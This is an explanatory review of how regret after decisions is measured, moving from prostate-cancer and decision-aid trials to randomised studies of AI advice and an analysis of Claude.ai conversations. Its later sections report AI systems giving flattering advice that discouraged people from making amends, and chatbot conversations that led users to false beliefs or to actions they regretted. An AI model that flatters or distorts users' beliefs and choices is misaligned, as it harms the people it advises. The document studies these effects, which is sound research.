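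Regret may also reflect the options a woman had. In the most recent surveys covered by *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, almost one in five sterilised women wanted a reversal. The paper links this desire to poor information about other contraceptives and to rules such as the 30-day wait before the operation under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A woman who had no good alternative may regret the result even if she did not decide badly.

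### Sixteen years after prostate surgery

Surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring the tumour can all be reasonable choices for a man with early prostate cancer, and they carry different risks. Lunger, Meissner and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, contacted 5,797 German men who had chosen surgery. The 3,408 who answered the regret question did so an average of 16.5 years after the operation, and 10.9% of them expressed regret, compared with 15% in a smaller group followed for a similar time.

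Lunger and colleagues counted a man as regretting his choice if he answered no when asked whether he would make the same choice again. They used only this item from the Decision Regret Scale, but the women with silicone implants showed that people can wish to choose differently without reporting regret. Martin, who was undecided on this item, would have had to answer yes or no. The 10.9% figure is also probably a little low. Men who did not respond had a lower quality of life, and among those who did respond, regret was nearly twice as common in men with a low quality of life (14.2%) as in the rest (7.6%).

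Men who remembered making the decision together with their doctor were the least likely to regret it (9.7%), compared with 11.7% of those who said they had decided themselves and 15.2% of those who said the doctor had decided. These figures don't establish that sharing decisions prevents regret, though Lunger and colleagues recommend it partly for that reason. The men were recalling a conversation from 16 years earlier, and regret may have changed how they remembered it, since a man who is unhappy with the result may come to remember that the doctor chose for him. To find out whether a better conversation lowers regret, researchers have to change the conversation and measure regret afterward.

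### Trials of decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, website or set of charts that lays out the benefits and risks of each option and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. It is probably the closest thing in medicine to an AI adviser that informs people and leaves the choice to them.

Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues (2016), in *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret*, tested a decision aid at three Dutch hospitals with 240 men who could have either surgery or radiotherapy. They randomly assigned 77 men to usual care (a discussion with their specialist) and 163 to usual care plus the decision aid. About a week after the first consultation, a researcher went through the aid's charts with each man in the second group. Most were told that 70 in 100 men have few or no erections two years after surgery, compared with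 40 in 100 after external radiotherapy, and that severe bowel problems affect 2 in 100 after surgery and 9 in 100 after radiotherapy. The men took the charts home and then decided with their urologist.

The trial measured regret with the Decision Regret Scale and three new scales. The new scales covered process, option and outcome regret, and each ran from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). Earlier research had found that patients remember a decision as easier when the treatment has gone well, so van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues measured process regret about two weeks after the decision, before treatment began. They took the other three measures 6 and 12 months after treatment.

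| Scale | Decision aid, 6 months | Usual care, 6 months | Decision aid, 12 months | Usual care, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option regret (1–5) | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Outcome regret (1–5) | 2.06 | 2.22 | 2.16 | 2.29 |
| Decision Regret Scale (0–100) | 14.2 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 19.4 |

Every difference favoured the decision aid, but none was statistically significant. Process regret was almost the same, at 1.85 with the aid and 1.83 without. Yet the aid had changed how the men made the decision. With it, 95% said they had taken part, compared with 83% under usual care.

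By twelve months, 140 men with the aid and 61 without it were still answering. With groups of that size, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about seven points on the Decision Regret Scale, but could easily miss a difference of three or four points.

Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues had planned from the start to look separately at men with serious side-effects, who made up about two-thirds of each group. Among these men, the average score on the Decision Regret Scale was 17.8 with the aid and 23.9 without it, though this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.061). Among the other men, the averages were almost the same (11.4 with the aid and 12.8 without). This pattern fits decision justification theory, since people with a bad result most need a justification. In an unplanned analysis of the men with serious side-effects, the aid was associated with lower option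 regret in those whose cancer was of intermediate or high risk, but with higher option regret in low-risk men (1.77 with the aid and 1.53 without). Perhaps low-risk men who had seen the figures felt they had accepted the side-effects for little benefit, but the groups were small and the pattern may not be replicated.

A second Dutch trial randomised 18 hospitals, with 382 patients, to counselling with an online decision aid or to usual care. *Longitudinal regret and information satisfaction after deciding* reports that 15% of the men regretted their choice after 12 months, whether or not they had used the aid. A larger share, 36%, were dissatisfied with the information they had received, so many evidently felt poorly informed but did not regret their choice.

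*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, supports this with pooled evidence. Decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100, made people nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and probably made their choices fit their values better, but did not change regret. Across 22 trials with 3,707 people, regret scores averaged 1.23 points lower with the aids, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher. Even a 3.05-point reduction is less than the change from moving one answer on the regret questionnaire by one step.

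The simplest explanation for why better-informed people regret their decisions just as much is that information seldom changes the result. In the first Dutch trial, the aid did not reduce side effects, which the men could regret however well they had chosen. Regret scores also have little room to fall when so many people already score near zero. If half of the patients score zero, an average reduction of 3 points would require a reduction of 6 points among the rest.

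Some doctors have worried that patients who take part in a decision will blame themselves when it goes badly, which would cancel any benefit. The Dutch data give this little support. Men who felt more responsible for the decision reported less option regret, with a correlation of −0.40, although men who were pleased with their choice may have been more willing to take responsibility for it. The trials give doctors no reason to withhold information for fear of causing regret.

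### What a low score can mean

Critics of regret questionnaires doubt that low scores show patients decided well. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, 49% of 108 men scored zero, and the median was 5. *Development and psychometric properties of a brief measure of subjective decision quality* (2014), which used a different questionnaire, also found mostly favorable answers. Between 70% and 89% of 320 women with breast cancer chose the most positive answer to each of six questions, including one about regret. The paper suggests that some of them needed to feel good about a decision they could not undo.

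The paper also replies that if the aim is to learn how patients feel about their decision, their answers may be valid by definition. That is fair, as long as nobody treats the answers as a measure of anything else. It also notes that patients' ratings of their own knowledge are often only weakly related to what they know, so a satisfied patient may have missed an important fact.

Researchers have also not agreed on a score at which regret becomes serious. *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* counts any score of 6 or more as regret. The radiotherapy study and the Canadian survey set the threshold at scores above 25, as does *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, which calls such scores a "high level" of regret. Among the 108 radiotherapy patients, 51% had some regret and 12% had strong regret,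 so the reported rate could be either figure, depending on the cutoff.

The threshold of 25 for "strong" regret is easy to cross. A patient scores exactly 25 by answering "agree", rather than "strongly agree", that the decision was right and wise and that they would repeat it, and "disagree", rather than "strongly disagree", that they regret it or that it did harm. Changing one "agree" to "neither" raises the score to 30, which counts as "strong" regret. Martin scored 40, well over the threshold, although he said that he did not regret his choice. Xu and colleagues calculated a threshold for the Chinese version, but Becerra Pérez and colleagues still called for more research on what scores mean to patients and clinicians. Trials can largely avoid the problem by comparing average scores, which requires no threshold.

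A more basic objection is that a single score combines different kinds of regret. Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011), in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, reviewed 32 articles and concluded that no existing questionnaire captured regret as researchers now understood it. In the Dutch trial, van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues analysed which of their own items went together and found that four of the Decision Regret Scale's five statements belonged with option regret, while the fifth, about harm, belonged with outcome regret. None of the five concerned how the patient decided. Martin's answer to the harm statement contributed 15 of his 40 points.

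After a year, the men's average agreement with "I regret the choice that was made" was 1.5 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for "I regret the side effects I experienced." Even separate scales can miss problems with the decision process. The new process scale had a correlation of −0.97 with an existing measure of informed choice, so it mostly measured whether the men felt informed. Someone who felt informed but rushed could have scored well on it.

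None of these scales separates the pain of regret from the opinion that another choice would have been better. Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues present one that does in *The Regret Elements Scale*. They found that the pain is associated with distress, and the opinion with preparing to do better next time. A developer who wanted users to learn from their decisions would welcome some regret of the second kind.

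People's standards can also change during follow-up. Lunger and colleagues suggest that older men may regret the operation less because they get used to lasting side-effects or expect some decline at their age anyway. Other men may regret it more after hearing about gentler treatments. In support of this second explanation, regret was more common among men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate, some of whom might have managed with monitoring alone. Neither age nor time since surgery made a clear difference overall. The two tendencies may have offset each other, in which case a stable regret rate would hide a good deal of change in individual men.

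Finally, asking patients about regret may cause it. Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, describe a patient in a study of breast cancer surgery who began to feel regret because the researchers asked about it. One case cannot show how common this is, and Oman and colleagues still consider regret a meaningful measure of how well patient and doctor decided together. They call for clearer definitions and better questions. Researchers could also measure the effect of asking by surveying a random half of the patients at six months and all of them at twelve. If the half surveyed twice reported more regret at twelve months, the first survey would be the likely cause.

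### From the clinic to the chat window

The five statements transfer easily to other decisions because none of them mentions illness. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, gave an Italian version to 2,534 students, who imagined everyday choices such as whether to play video games or keep a promise to someone. The items still formed a single scale. But the students had made no real decision and nobody followed them up, so the study can't show whether the scale would work a year after a resignation or a divorce. Students who preferred to decide rationally reported more regret than those who decided on impulse or avoided deciding. If AI users are similar, an assistant that attracts careful people could look worse than one that attracts careless people.

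Patients' regret scores average about 16 after decisions about serious illness, so a score of 16 among users of an AI assistant would be weak evidence that its advice was good. Researchers also need a large comparison group. Individual scores in the Dutch trial had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, a comparison of two assistants would need roughly 160 users of each at the end of the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 450 of each for a three-point difference. The decision-aid trials suggest that the actual difference may be even smaller. An assistant could greatly improve users' understanding without changing their regret, so researchers should also test whether users knew the main facts and chose in line with what they cared about.

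Health care differs most from AI advice in what the researcher knows beforehand. According to *Critical Synthesis Package* (Horst, 2015), the regret questionnaire opens with "Please think about the decision you made about", and the researcher fills in the rest. A hospital can do this because its records show which treatment the patient had, when, and usually which alternatives were suitable. The records also include test results and side effects to compare with the regret score, and the patient's address for follow-up. An operation is also permanent, so "the choice that was made" still refers to the same thing 16 years later.

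A developer's transcript doesn't show whether Ruth left her job. If she did, she could have gone back, or left again for somewhere else. A question about "your decision to leave the hospital" will make no sense to someone who stayed. If the wording is only "your decision", each person can choose which decision to rate.

The date from which follow-up is counted also matters. Ruth resigned within three weeks of the conversation, but another user who asked the same question on the same day might hesitate for ten months before resigning. If the researcher contacts both a year after the chat, Ruth will have had more than eleven months to find out what leaving was like, and the other user will have had two.

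## Randomised trials that follow people after advice

Researchers who run a trial know the day each person received the advice and can plan in advance to ask everyone what they did next. If they also assign the advice at random, they can make a comparison that isn't possible with a survey of users. The groups should be alike on average in temperament and circumstances, so a later difference between them probably comes from the advice. Researchers can't observe what would have happened to Ruth if the assistant had told her to stay, but they could compare a thousand people in her position who were told to leave with a thousand who were told to stay.

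### Two to three weeks after a talk with GPT-4o

In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2025 trial, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults choose one of three subjects (health, careers or relationships), answer 16 questions about it, and fill in questionnaires on mood and well-being. A computer then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight versions offered personal advice and covered every combination of three settings: strong or minimal safety instructions, specific or general advice, and whether GPT-4o had access to the person's background and answers. In the ninth, people talked about a hobby or interest. Because all nine versions were equally likely, the hobby group had only about 250 people, while the advice groups had about 2,050 combined.

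Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between groups. Pay rose from at least £12 an hour in the first session to £18 in the second, which may have helped retention.

In the advice groups, 75.6% of people followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. This 16-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 22 points. Giving GPT-4o access to personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two settings made no clear difference. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had done what GPT-4o suggested. The share who followed the advice hardly varied with how consequential, irreversible or time-consuming GPT-4o rated the suggested action. All these figures rely on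 people's own reports.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining 90 questionnaire items into a single score, on which one point is roughly one standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 points worse in the advice groups than in the hobby group (range 0.03 to 0.15). Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 points and could easily have been zero. The researchers describe the first result as a temporary reduction in well-being, but they also report that the hobby talk gave people a brief lift, so the advice may only have lifted people less than the hobby talk did.

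People whose personal information GPT-4o could see scored 0.05 points higher at follow-up than the other advice groups (range 0.01 to 0.08). This gain was small, and their score was almost identical to the hobby group's. Advice also does not seem to have harmed a subgroup that the averages would miss, since about 6–8% of people got markedly worse on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, whichever conversation they had.

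One conversation was unlikely to change a 90-item score for long. Sleeping better or finally talking to a difficult manager is a real benefit, but most of the items are about other parts of life. The trial also provides little evidence about rare, serious harm, because a second AI model checked every message and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

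On the first day, participants rated how concrete, safe, surprising and valuable the advice was, whether they meant to follow it, and whether they would recommend the chatbot. At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", with answers on a five-point scale. The advice and hobby groups gave similar answers. The outcome measures did not include regret or whether people thought they had decided well.

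Good advice can help in ways other than making someone feel better. A man whom GPT-4o persuaded to see a doctor about a lump might truthfully answer that the advice made him feel much worse. The question's wording also assumes that people followed the advice, but some who answered had not.

### Why followers felt better

At follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 points more among people who had followed GPT-4o's personal advice than among those who had not. The gap was 0.17 points in the hobby group, so a developer would be wrong to present the first result as proof that the personal advice works. Followers also scored about one point higher than non-followers on the question about feeling better, whether the advice concerned their problems or their hobbies.

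The most likely explanation is that people who followed the suggestions already differed from those who didn't. Someone who is ready to make changes will act on suggestions and may also be about to feel better anyway. Some participants may have wanted to please the researchers, and so reported both following the advice and feeling well. Part of the gap was already there at the end of the first conversation (0.05 points in the advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group), before anyone could have acted on the suggestions, which supports this kind of explanation.

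Luettgau and colleagues also consider the possibility that acting on almost any reasonable suggestion does people good. Their trial can't rule this out because it randomised which conversation people had, not whether they followed the advice. Researchers can't make people resign or get divorced for an experiment, but they can encourage a random subset of people to act, then estimate how acting affected those who did so because of the encouragement.

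### Major life decisions by coin toss

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports a trial that randomised advice by coin toss. In January 2013, the economist Steven Levitt opened a website for people who were struggling with a decision. They picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", said how likely they were to make the change, and then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt urged people to follow the coin within two months, and surveyed them two and six months after the toss. About 30% also named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed separately.

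Over about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Outside raters judged both questions important, along with going back to school, having a child and starting a business. They rated questions about dieting, tattoos and facial hair as less important.

People often followed the coin toss, even though it had no connection to their circumstances. Two months later, half of those who got heads had made the change, compared with a quarter of those who got tails. The effect was smaller for important decisions, at about 11 percentage points. The toss influenced even people who had called the change certain. About 80% of them made it after heads, compared with fewer than half after tails.

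The coin toss is useful for studying AI advice because its result has no connection with the person's prospects, so people who got heads and people who got tails started out alike on average. If an AI assistant recommends leaving mostly to users with savings and no dependants, the users told to leave and those told to stay would have fared differently even without the advice.

### From the effect of advice to the effect of acting

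Levitt's study used an encouragement design, in which researchers randomise a push towards an action and let participants decide whether to take it. The three steps of the analysis are easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 people in Ruth's position are randomly assigned to hear "leave" and another 1,000 to hear "stay". Later, average happiness is 6.9 out of 10 in the first group and 6.7 in the second. Being advised to leave rather than stay therefore raised average happiness by 0.2 points.

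The next step is to compare how many people resigned in each group. Suppose 600 did in the first and 400 in the second. Since the groups are alike, about 400 people in each would have resigned whatever the advice, another 400 would have stayed regardless, and 200 followed the advice they got.

Finally, the researcher divides one difference by the other. The 800 people whose choice didn't depend on the advice did the same thing in both groups, so the whole difference in happiness must come from the remaining 200. A gap of 0.2 points across 1,000 people adds up to 200 points, or one point for each of those 200 people. In general:

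Effect of acting = (average outcome when advised to act − average outcome when advised not to) / (share who act when advised to − share who act when advised not to)

The table applies this to Levitt's important decisions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Important decisions | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share who made the change after heads | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
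| Extra happiness after heads (10-point scale) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Estimated effect of making the change | 0.55 (−0.42 to 1.52) | 2.15 (0.88 to 3.43) |
| Simple gap between people who changed and people who did not | 0.78 | 1.01 |

At six months, dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives 2.15 points. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes this as an effect of about one standard deviation, which is very large for a single decision. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. For the less important decisions, making the change had no clear effect on happiness at either date.

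A study that ended after two months would have found no clear effect on happiness, even for the important decisions. Perhaps the benefits of leaving a job or a partner take time to appear. But the two estimates are imprecise, and fewer people answered the second survey, so part of the apparent growth in the effect could be chance.

A survey without a coin toss would have to rely on the comparison in the last row of the table. People who made a change tended to be younger, poorer and less often married than those who didn't, so the difference in their happiness may have had other causes. The comparison also includes people who were never in doubt, such as those in disastrous marriages.

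### What the division assumes

The division gives the right answer only under several assumptions, including that the push is random, which the coin guarantees, and that it changes what a fair number of people do. At two months, the coin had shifted the share of people who moved house by only 0.4 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number produced an estimated benefit of 56 points on a 10-point scale. The estimate for quitting a job after six months is less implausible, at 5.2 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7. Quitting a job probably made some of these people happier, but this result doesn't justify expecting a five-point gain.

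Another assumption is that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. A few users who resign because the assistant told them to stay would bias the estimate.

The hardest condition to meet is that the push affects the outcome only through the action. People who ignored the coin toss might feel guilty, whether or not they made the change. People who got heads disobeyed more often than people who got tails, so guilt would lower happiness more in the heads group and make change look less beneficial than it was. Other side effects could make change look more beneficial. Levitt suggests that some people may like to leave a decision to a coin because they expect to regret it less.

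A conversation with an AI assistant can affect people in many more ways than a coin toss, such as by comforting them, alarming them or changing what they want. In the GPT-4o trial, the effect of following the advice can't be estimated by dividing the difference in well-being at follow-up (−0.02) by the difference in advice-following (0.16). The result, −0.12, would imply that following the advice made people slightly less happy, but the hobby group had followed a different kind of advice, and the two conversations themselves affected people's mood. Researchers could come closer to isolating the effect of following the advice by giving both groups the same conversation except for the final recommendation.

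Even then, felt regret would be difficult to use as an outcome. If Ruth ignores the advice to leave and later wishes she had taken it, the advice has increased her regret without changing what she did. The formula would wrongly count this increase as an effect on the people who followed the advice. The formula is safer to use with income or health, which depend less on what Ruth remembers the assistant saying.

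The result also applies only to people whose decision the coin toss could change. Levitt wanted to study these people because knowing how divorce affects a happy couple doesn't help someone who is undecided. They are also the right people for judging AI advice, which can't do much for those who would act the same way regardless. But researchers can't identify them individually, since nobody knows what a person who got heads and resigned would have done after tails.

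A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant may not need the division. The 0.24 points in the table are the average effect of being told to change, including on people who ignored the advice. This kind of figure is more useful for the developer's choice because it requires only that the advice was random. Ruth wants to know whether leaving is a good idea, so the 2.15 points are the relevant figure for her. If hardly anyone takes the advice, its average effect can be near zero even when the decision it recommends is a very good one.

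### Happiness and the right decision

In the two-month survey only, Levitt also asked whether people thought they had made the correct decision and whether they would decide the same way again. Both questions come close to regret. Levitt scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for people who were unsure. For important decisions, making the change raised the first score by an estimated 0.46 and the second by 0.29, and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

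Two months after the toss, people who had made a major change because of the coin were more convinced that they had decided correctly, but they were not clearly happier. They may have recognised a good decision before it made them happier, or they may have been justifying a choice they could no longer undo. The six-month survey could have helped to separate these explanations, but it did not repeat the questions.

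The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Across all decisions, happiness at two months correlated at only 0.18 with saying the decision was correct and 0.10 with being willing to make it again. The two questions about the decision correlated at just 0.28 with each other, although most people would expect them to measure nearly the same thing. A researcher who asked only one of them could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

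### Who answers the survey

Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six months. Some people never got the second survey because the study ended first, and many others didn't reply. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if different kinds of people drop out of each.

Friends and relatives could report how someone was doing even after that person stopped answering, which provides a rare check on bias from missing replies. For important decisions, people who followed the coin were more likely to reply at six months (75%) than people who went against it (68%). Levitt estimates that this difference accounts for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour at that point. People who had made a change and were happy also seemed especially likely to reply, which would exaggerate the unadjusted gap in happiness between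 those who changed and those who did not by about 20%.

Neither pattern necessarily biases the estimated effect of making a change. It would be more serious if happy people replied more often after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt found no sign of this, but the check relied on fewer than 500 friends' reports. By a rough calculation, that is too few to rule out a bias large enough to produce most of the 0.24-point difference. Statisticians can put bounds on the bias from missing answers, but the bounds are often wide.

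The friends agreed with the participants about 90% of the time on whether an important change had happened, and they also rated the people who had made changes as happier. Levitt regretted not asking them about the decision as well. A follow-up study of AI advice could likewise ask each user to name someone who would notice whether the user had changed jobs and how they were getting on.

The participants were also unusual. Most had heard of the site through *Freakonomics*, the popular economics series that Levitt co-wrote, and they were willing to let a coin influence a major decision. Levitt does not expect to learn how they fared in later years, because the study's purpose and results are now public and could bias their answers. Researchers who want to follow people for a decade may therefore have to choose between publishing early and avoiding this bias.

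### Business advice in Kenya

Happiness ratings can be hard to interpret, and some researchers measure more objective outcomes. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to print shops. The researchers randomly assigned each owner either an AI adviser or a standard business guide. The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and owners used it through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. One owner asked how a milk seller could sell a wider range of products, and another asked about changing a restaurant's menu.

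The guide was a kind of placebo. Receiving any help can prompt owners to think harder about their business, or to report better figures to the people who helped them. If both groups receive help, these effects should roughly cancel out. The researchers surveyed the owners four times in the two months after access began, and 97% completed all four surveys.

The main outcome combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit. On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference (0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial lost nearly 10% with the AI adviser, while those above the median gained about 15%. The loss remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the gain did not.

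In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked about harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they instead conclude that the difference came from which suggestions the owners put into practice, not from the questions or the answers. In an appendix, they illustrate how this could happen with a list of suggestions that includes cutting prices, which might lower profits, and renting out new gaming accessories, which might raise them. An owner with good judgement picks the accessories, while an owner without it may cut prices.

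An expert who read only the transcripts could have rated the advice equally good for both groups. The near-zero average also doesn't show that the advice was harmless, since a list of options that a capable person can sort through may harm someone who can't. A single well-chosen suggestion from the assistant might serve that person better, but the trial did not test this.

Because of randomisation, these results also approximate calculated regret, at least for groups. Nobody knows what a particular owner would have earned with the business guide, but the control group shows what such owners earned on average. By that comparison, the weaker owners would have done better without the AI adviser. They may not have felt any regret, though, since they never saw the profits they had missed.

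### Clinicians' errors and patients' recovery

Sometimes one person receives the advice and another lives with the result. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' records during a patient's visit. Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, developed the tool and studied it with OpenAI. Clinicians still make every decision, but the tool shows them a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for moderate concerns, and a red warning for serious problems that they have to read before going on.

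The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues call it a cluster-assigned quality improvement study, meaning that the tool was assigned by clinician rather than by patient. They measured quality of care, clinicians' opinions and patients' recovery.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors, as judged by independent doctors from the records | 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment with the tool |
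| Opinions of clinicians who had the tool | All who answered said it improved their care, and 75% said the effect was substantial |
| Patients who said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better | 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without it (not statistically significant) |

The reduction in errors that Korom and colleagues found is better evidence for AI Consult than the clinicians' opinions, which alone would have made the tool look like a complete success. The reduction is also large enough to matter. They calculate that the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. But the doctors were judging written records, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records. Some of the improvement, particularly the 32% drop in history-taking errors, may reflect fuller notes as well as better care.

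The trial could have missed a benefit to patients. More than 95% felt better in each group, as people with common illnesses usually do, so there was little room for improvement. Detecting a true difference between 3.8% and 4.3% would take about 24,000 patients in each group, even if every visit were independent, and the whole study had fewer than 40,000 visits. A wrong prescription may also do harm that a patient hasn't noticed by the time of the call. For example, an unnecessary antibiotic can encourage resistant bacteria.

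The study does give one sign of a longer-lasting effect. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. They seem to have learned to avoid the problems before the tool pointed them out. An assistant that teaches its users to decide better could have value beyond its individual answers, but a survey about a single decision would miss this benefit.

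### Flattering advice

Clinicians at Penda liked a tool that interrupted them to point out mistakes, but in their private lives people may prefer an adviser that takes their side. In experiments published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted flattering AI advice more and were less willing to make amends with the other person in a conflict after receiving it. If making amends would have helped, users rate such advice well at first but end up worse off for it.

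These experiments measured people's reactions only in the same session. They show that flattery changes what people intend to do, but not how many apologies it prevents. Someone who leaves the conversation feeling blameless may reconsider the next morning, or after hearing the other side of the story from a friend. The damage could also grow, because a quarrel becomes harder to repair the longer it lasts.

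In the GPT-4o trial, which did have a follow-up, overall sycophancy in the conversations was not related to whether people later followed the advice. When Luettgau and colleagues looked at the components of sycophancy separately, people were more likely to have followed advice from conversations with more flattery. They had not planned this analysis, and they didn't vary the flattery at random, so the users who received more of it may have been more likely to act anyway.

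Combining the two methods would give a better answer. Researchers could randomly assign people in the middle of a quarrel to a flattering or a frank assistant, and ask a month later whether they had apologised, were still on speaking terms, and regretted how they had handled it. As in Levitt's study, they could also put some of the same questions to someone else, ideally the other person in the quarrel, who would not have heard the assistant's flattery.

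## Regret in chat records and user surveys

Trials take months to plan and cover only the people who sign up. Developers already hold records of millions of ordinary conversations, and in a few of them users return, unprompted, to say how things turned out. Ruth, for example, might reopen her old conversation after a year and type "I should never have listened to you". Researchers can search for messages like this or ask people directly whether they regret following AI advice, but the two methods give very different figures.

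### Searching for regret in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in January 2026, analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that took place during one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

The researchers were mainly studying what they call disempowerment, rather than regret. A conversation is disempowering if it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work, or lead them to put pay and job titles above the creative work they care about. It might also draft a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, which they then send unchanged.

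A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers looked at what users wrote after they acted. Someone who writes "I can't believe I listened to what you said" has probably done something they didn't really want to do.

The researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix computer code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. Finally, the researchers used language models to group similar conversations and summarise each group, so that they could see patterns without reading anyone's messages.

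Opus counted an action only if the transcript showed that the user had done something specific because of Claude, and had either expressed regret or resentment about it or recognised that it did not reflect their own judgement. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would make the link to Claude clear, while "I made a terrible decision last week" would not, because it doesn't mention Claude. Opus did not count plans or regret about code that failed. About 270 conversations (0.018%) met both conditions.

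A conversation met the rule for beliefs if the user said it had convinced them of something false, whether or not they expressed regret or acted on the belief. Opus found this in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. It found none in which a user disowned a value judgement they had taken from Claude.

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped to word. Many regretted it immediately. The summary illustrates this with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things", which are not exact quotations. Some users had been rejected or blocked, so part of the regret was about the outcome. But they also felt that they had let someone else speak for them, which is process regret.

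In a similar group of conversations, users had come to hold false beliefs, for example that the police were watching them or that someone was secretly in love with them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Unlike users in the previous group, most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret.

### How reliable the counts are

To test the severity ratings, Sharma and colleagues had a person rate 50 conversations on the same seven scales as Opus. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. They could not test the search for regret this way because clear examples are rare. Instead, they adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of known cases. They argue that false alarms must be uncommon, since an unreliable classifier would have produced many obvious mistakes in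 the larger dataset those cases came from.

Even a low error rate matters when regret is this rare. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort actions, and Opus found regret in about 2% of them. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the 13,000, nearly half of the 270 cases would be mistakes. Nobody read the flagged conversations to check, because the study's privacy rules allowed only automated processing. In a separate test, the first filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated as moderate or severe.

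The count also doesn't quite match what most people would mean by regret about advice. It includes users who regret relying on the chatbot at all, as in "I keep coming back to you even though I know I shouldn't". It leaves out people who weighed Claude's advice, made their own choice and were unlucky. Ruth is arguably one of these. Opus would probably count her if she wrote "I followed your recommendation and it was a mistake", but probably not if she wrote that she had thought it over carefully and it hadn't worked out, even though her regret could be the same.

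### Regret that never reaches the chatbot

Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound, mainly because people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot. Someone who has lost a job or a partner has more urgent things to do, and complaining to a chatbot won't compensate them. Others may not yet know that anything is wrong, and the researchers compare them to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise it only years later.

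The study's design is another reason. Opus read each conversation separately and had to find evidence that the user had acted because of that conversation, so the method works only when the advice, the action and the complaint all appear in the same transcript. If Ruth opened a new chat after a year and wrote "You told me to take that job", the transcript would contain her regret but not the advice, so she would probably not count.

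This favours decisions with quick results. A man who texts his former girlfriend may know within minutes that it was a mistake, and needing help with her reply gives him a reason to return to the same chat. Ruth would have to scroll back through a year of conversations to find the right one. Even if most people who took career advice from Claude came to regret it, very little of that regret would show up in a study like this. Comparing regret rates between topics would therefore partly measure how fast people get results.

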